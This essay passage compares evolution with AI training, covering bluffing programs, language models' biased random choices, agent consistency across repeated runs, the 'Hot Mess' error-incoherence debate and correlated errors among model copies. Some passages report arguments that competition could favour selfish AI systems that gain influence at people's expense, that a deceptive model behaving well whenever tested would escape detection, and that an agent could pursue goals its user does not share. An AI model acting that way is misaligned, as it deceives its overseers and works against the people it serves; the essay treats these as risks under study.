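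By making each step more reliable, training can let a model solve problems that were practically out of reach, even if the model learns no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half of the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time.

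The two sides therefore disagree partly about what to count as a new ability. Yuan and colleagues argue more convincingly about whether pass@256 can settle the question, but Yue and colleagues are still right that, in practice, ordinary training can make a model better for someone who needs one good answer and worse for someone who can check hundreds.

### Programs that have to bluff

As in the escape game, the averaging argument fails when an opponent adapts. Poker is a clear case.

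In a simplified poker hand, the pot holds 10 chips, and one player has a half chance of holding the winning cards and knows whether it does. This player can bet 10 chips or show its cards. If it bets, the opponent can fold, giving up the pot, or call by matching the bet. The first player should always bet with winning cards, so it only has to decide how often to bluff with losing ones.

| How often the first player bluffs with losing cards | Opponent's best reply to a bet | First player's average gain |
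|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | 5 chips |
| Always | Call | 5 chips |
| Half of the time | Either | 7.5 chips |

A program can learn such a mixture by playing against itself. In the method behind many strong poker programs, the program keeps a running total, for each decision, of how much more it would have won with each alternative. This total is called regret, and the program chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. Its strategy may keep shifting as each side adapts to the other, much as predators and prey circled their equilibrium in the escape game. But in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium, and the program can store that average and play it.

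Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, has far too many possible positions for a program to work through in this way. DeepNash, which DeepMind presented in 2022, learnt the game by playing against itself, guided by a neural network. It varies its starting arrangement so that opponents can't learn where its pieces are. It also reduces the randomness of its play by discarding moves with very low probabilities before it chooses, since these are likely to be mistakes.

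Even an agent that bluffs doesn't strictly need to choose at random. It could follow a deterministic rule, such as bluffing whenever the lowest of its losing cards is red. An opponent that knew the rule would gain nothing, because it can't see the card before deciding whether to call.

### Asking a language model to toss a coin

Language models are much worse at choosing randomly than programs built for games. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked a model to make each type of random choice 200 times. It picked heads in 85% of coin tosses, 7 in 97% of choices from 1 to 10, and 42 in 78% of choices from 1 to 100. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 just over half the time. Five other model families also favoured certain numbers, though not all the same ones.

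An opponent could easily exploit such habits. In matching pennies, a player that always chose heads would match this model 85% of the time. A model's preferred answer can also vary with the wording. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models chose heads and tails almost equally often in one language but almost always gave the same answer in another. Most of the models did well when asked for a random four-digit PIN, so the severity of the problem depends on the kind of choice.

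Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, tested a wider range of random processes with 448 problems, such as drawing a number from a named distribution or shuffling a short list. They asked each model for 100 separate answers per problem and used a lenient statistical test to check whether the answers could have come from the right distribution. No model passed on more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed on 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5%, while the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B passed on 18%. The main tests did not let the models reason before answering, and allowing it improved the scores somewhat but did not fix this weakness.

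Abaskohi and colleagues cite an experiment in which models stated the correct mixed strategy for a game but still made biased choices, so the difficulty is not simply in working out the right probabilities. Each request in these tests was also separate, so a model could not use its earlier answers to balance later ones. To simulate a fair coin, it has to give heads and tails equal probabilities on every request.

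Training seems to make it harder for models to behave randomly. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, and in all 15 usable pairs the trained version chose numbers less evenly. Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, since teaching a model to imitate example answers also reduces the variety of its writing. Both kinds of training favour one good answer to each question, which prepares a model poorly for requests with many equally good answers.

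However, a model can use randomness from an outside source. Abaskohi and colleagues cite other work in which leading models could turn a supplied random number into a draw from a target distribution. A model playing poker could therefore set how often it bluffs and use an ordinary pseudo-random generator for each draw, as long as its opponent can't see the number.

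## Where the comparison between evolution and artificial agents holds and fails

Natural selection and reinforcement learning both make successful behaviour more common, and neither requires the agent to understand why the behaviour succeeds. But they act on different things and combine results differently. Some programmers instead use evolutionary algorithms, which copy and alter a population of agents. Developers and users also exert selection when they choose which finished models to keep.

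| | Natural selection | Reinforcement learning | Evolutionary algorithm | Choice by developers and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Individuals' genes | The actions one agent tries | The settings of many agents | Whole models |
| What carries over | Genes, with mutations | The same agent, slightly adjusted | Copies of high-scoring agents, with random changes | Exact copies, plus data and methods for successors |
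| What counts as success | Surviving offspring | Reward | A score the programmer chooses | Test results, usefulness, price |
| How results combine | They multiply over generations | They add up over separate episodes | Usually an average over many trials | Partly by averages, partly by the worst failures |

The last row matters most for randomness. Suppose a programmer trains an agent on the 60/40 problem from the discussion of bet-hedging, with a reward of 3 for the action that suits the conditions and 0 for the other. If the agent chooses *a* with probability *p*, a standard update changes the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by

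*ηp*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for *a* and *b*, and *η* is the size of the step. These changes add up. Conditions that favour *a* push *p* up more often than conditions that favour *b* push it down, so with small steps the agent drifts towards always choosing *a*.

This happens even if every episode in a batch shares the same conditions. With *η* at 0.1 and *p* at 50%, a batch that favours *b* only lowers *p* to about 48%, whereas a bad generation would wipe out a lineage that always chose *a*. Ordinary training therefore responds to shared risk much as selection responds to independent risk, and does not favour bet-hedging. To get the 60/40 mixture, the programmer would have to score a large group of agents together under shared conditions and reward the logarithm of the group's total.

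It is debatable whether this kind of training is selection. Most training uses gradient descent, a method that makes small corrections. *Optimisation*, an online essay about selective and predictive processes, classes gradient descent as selective. One reader objects that it has no pool of candidates to cull. Another replies that evolution and gradient descent both take small local steps with almost no foresight, so we could think of training as selecting among possible steps.

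The essay also points out that selection produces behaviour that may fit new conditions poorly. People evolved drives that once led to more offspring, but people now use contraceptives. Similarly, an agent trained where nobody was trying to predict it would have been under no pressure to become unpredictable, and an opponent could exploit its habits once it was in use.

### Populations of artificial agents

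Evolutionary algorithms are closer to biology because they have variation, copying and culling. If the programmer tested each agent once per generation, under the same conditions for all, and copied agents in proportion to their scores, bet-hedging could evolve for the same reason as in animals. But the programmer usually averages many trials. Over 1,000 varied trials of the 60/40 problem, an agent that always chose *a* would average 1.8, give or take about 0.05, and one that mixed 60/40 would average 1.56, so the first would almost always rank higher. A programmer can also restore an extinct line from a saved file.

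Competition among artificial agents can favour unpredictability and lead populations to cycle through strategies, as in the escape game. But programmers often keep old versions of agents as opponents so that newer ones don't forget how to beat them, whereas a prey species never meets its extinct predators again.

### Selection by developers and users

Developers release some versions of a model and discard others, and users move their work to whichever model serves them best. This could favour consistency. For example, suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of attempts, but the first always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, while the second has a 60% chance on every task. If each success gains the user 1 point and each failure loses 1, a user who has learnt what the first agent can do hands over only those 60 tasks and gains 60 points. A user who hands all 100 tasks to the second agent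 gains 60 − 40 = 20 points on average.

The ranking reverses if the user can check several attempts, as with pass@*k*. In five attempts, the second agent would solve about 99 of the 100 tasks, and the first would still solve 60.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make a similar distinction. A programmer who reviews an assistant's suggestions can tolerate inconsistency, but nobody catches the mistakes of an agent that issues refunds unsupervised. They suggest that organisations could require a minimum level of consistency before deploying an agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes running agents repeatedly and setting the minimum acceptable results in advance.

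These proposals don't show that buyers already choose this way. Rabanser and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. But that category included invented facts and other inaccuracies, which a perfectly consistent model could repeat every time. People also want variety when they use AI for brainstorming.

Buyers can also select only for behaviour they can see. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran one set of 87 tasks five times, and an agent passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. Running each task once can't distinguish the 12 tasks the agent always passed from the 12 it sometimes passed.

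### Would competition favour selfish systems?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection operates wherever systems differ and compete, and that a species which looks after itself usually does better than one which makes sacrifices for other species. By the same logic, artificial agents that put their own interests ahead of people's could outlast those that don't. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense. One example is an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, so the term does not require a selfish motive.

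One objection to the comparison is that developers, unlike droughts and hawks, can foresee which traits they are selecting and refuse to copy them. That makes the process more like animal breeding, where the results depend on what the breeder wants. A new agent also need not inherit its predecessor's traits, since a developer can train it from scratch and leave out an unwanted one.

The usual reply is that breeders compete too. A company that rejects a profitable but less controllable system may lose customers to a competitor that accepts it. *Optimisation* discusses the related worry that selective pressures already drive much of civilisation and could come to shape AI systems too. It gives only a little weight to the answer that this won't happen because nobody wants it. How far Hendrycks's conclusion holds therefore depends on whether developers notice such traits and can afford to reject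 them. Even if it holds, the successful systems might or might not be predictable, because a system could gain influence by being dependable or by being hard to anticipate.

### Do repeated runs agree?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One had 165 questions that required web browsing and work with files. The other simulated an airline's customer service, with 26 tasks left after the removal of 24 faulty ones. Each model attempted every task five times. For a task that a model solves in a proportion *p* of its runs, outcome consistency is

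(2*p* − 1)²

This equals 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half succeed. Four successes out of five give only 0.36.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability, which combines consistency with other measures, had improved only slightly over 24 months, although accuracy had risen steadily. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One possible reason is that larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

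Outcome consistency alone looks somewhat more encouraging. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the four most accurate agents (75% to 80%) also had the highest outcome consistency (0.81 to 0.87). Ten agents with accuracy between 28% and 71% had consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.73. The least accurate agent, at 17%, scored 0.80. An agent that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails has little room to vary, so consistency should eventually rise as accuracy improves further.

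Weak agents can look dependable. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that early model an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76 on the airline tasks. If the model had a 20.5% chance of success on every task, its consistency over five runs would average about 0.48. Its actual consistency was higher because it mostly failed the same tasks each time.

Newer models still get inconsistent results when they repeat the same task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 507 business tasks and ran each task 20 times. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of solving a task 20 times in a row averaged 17.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 47.5%.

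OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for succeeding on a single attempt, at 58.3%, but second for succeeding on 20 attempts in a row, at 46.9%. If it had a 58.3% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about once in 50,000 times. Its successes must therefore be concentrated in tasks it almost always solves, like those of the first agent in the example above.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming agents, found a similar contrast. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 9. But Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, and Astra did on 36. Users who need the first attempt to be right might prefer Astra, while those who can check several attempts might prefer Opus. If both kinds of user are common, both kinds of model could survive selection.

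A third model, Claude Fable 5.1, varied most within tasks, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. Yet its overall score was the most stable from run to run, because good and bad luck on different tasks cancelled out. Independent risks to individuals average out in the same way across a large lineage, but a user with one important task benefits little from this averaging.

Variation in an agent's behaviour may also be harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models and found that they usually picked the same tools in the same order but varied the details of their requests. Only the choice and order of tools predicted success. Clear instructions did more for consistency than the choice of model. Using other tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that the order of actions varied more than the types of action.

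### Why identical prompts give different outputs

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it, so that the model would always pick its most likely token, but runs still differed. They name rounding errors and changes in server load among the causes, citing 2025 work from the company Thinking Machines Lab.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process many users' requests in groups, and the size of a group can affect the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its answer may then differ too.

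Server load is a cue that the user does not record, like the wind when prey flee in the field. For agents that browse the web, changes to the pages they visit are another such cue.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

A model that gives different answers may still fail in a systematic way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not:

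error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly has an average squared error of 0.2. Its bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 80%. A model that always gets the same fifth of the questions wrong and the rest right has the same average squared error, but its error-incoherence is 0.

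Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of different sizes on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 answers to each question. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were also more incoherent in the longer attempts, although both groups were about equally accurate.

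The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems on complex tasks are likely to fail inconsistently, in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

In the blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A highly capable model that made very few errors could score as incoherent, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments.

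Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's co-authors, apologised for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post but defended the main findings, maintaining that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent and that the link between coherence and task length is very robust. Sohl-Dickstein adds that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. But the tests would miss this bias in a model that behaved well whenever it was tested.

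The link with reasoning length may also come from the questions rather than the models. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly support more of the possible answers than a short one.

A more technical problem affects the results on model size. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that when each attempt gives a single answer, the study's main formula counts almost all the error as variance whenever the most common answer is right. A model that is wrong once in 30 attempts and one that is wrong 14 times would both have close to 100% of their error counted as variance. Larger models' most common answers are right more often, which can by itself make their errors look more incoherent. On four alternative measures, incoherence fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family.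 Hägele and colleagues report patterns similar to their main results with two other ways of dividing the error, but the evidence that larger models fail more incoherently is now weak.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that artificial agents' average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first mistake. These results measure the amount of error, not how much of it is inconsistent.

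### Many copies of one model

Combining several answers reduces error when the errors are inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging *n* answers divided the variance by *n* and left the bias unchanged. In the example above, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and the total error from 0.2 to 0.08. Averaging would not reduce the error of the model that always fails the same questions.

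The same applies to copies of an artificial agent that work together. Suppose five copies vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, whether there are five copies or 5,000.

Copies of a model share risk, like animals that all nest in the same bank. But unlike the members of a bet-hedging lineage, they haven't been selected to spread that risk. A developer runs thousands of copies because one performs well, and their behaviour varies mostly because of random sampling and the different tasks users set. A shared failure also doesn't destroy the model, since the developer can correct it and start again, but by then it may have affected many users at once.

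Using several different models would spread the risk if their errors were unrelated, but the models may vary less than one might hope. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers per request from each model, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. For the 25 models they describe in detail, answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

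Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. But two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even if they express quite different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than Jiang and colleagues' comparison suggested.

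Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, which is also a very old human metaphor. The researchers tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Rewording the request, for example by asking the model to avoid clichés, made the answers more varied but didn't clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

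Research that Hägele and colleagues cite suggests that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve. If so, replacing some copies of a model with another company's model would protect users less than they might expect from the number of models. This research is more directly relevant than similarities in the models' metaphors, because models can use similar metaphors without making the same mistakes.

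### Repeatable and foreseeable behaviour

A deterministic system can still surprise its users. A payment program might work every day except 29 February, when it pays every bill twice. Rerunning that day's bills would give the same result, but few users would foresee the failure. Conversely, nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, yet a casino can plan its finances around the odds.

A language model can respond consistently to a repeated prompt and still be hard to predict, because users rarely phrase a request the same way twice. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task five times without changing its meaning, and found that some models lost much more accuracy than others. A model might always handle "cancel my subscription" correctly and always mishandle "end my plan", so rerunning either request would not reveal the inconsistency.

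Knowing an agent's odds of success is useful, but a user may still not know which tasks will fail. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task, and succeeds on 70% of them, states its odds accurately but gives no warning of particular failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matched their average success better than earlier models' did. Recent models were also better at separating likely successes from likely failures on the airline tasks, but not on the web-browsing tasks, where some were worse.

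Behaviour that is repeatable and foreseeable may still be harmful. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent and accurate about its own confidence while pursuing goals that its user does not share. Repeating a test that failed to expose those goals would not help, because the agent would behave the same way again.
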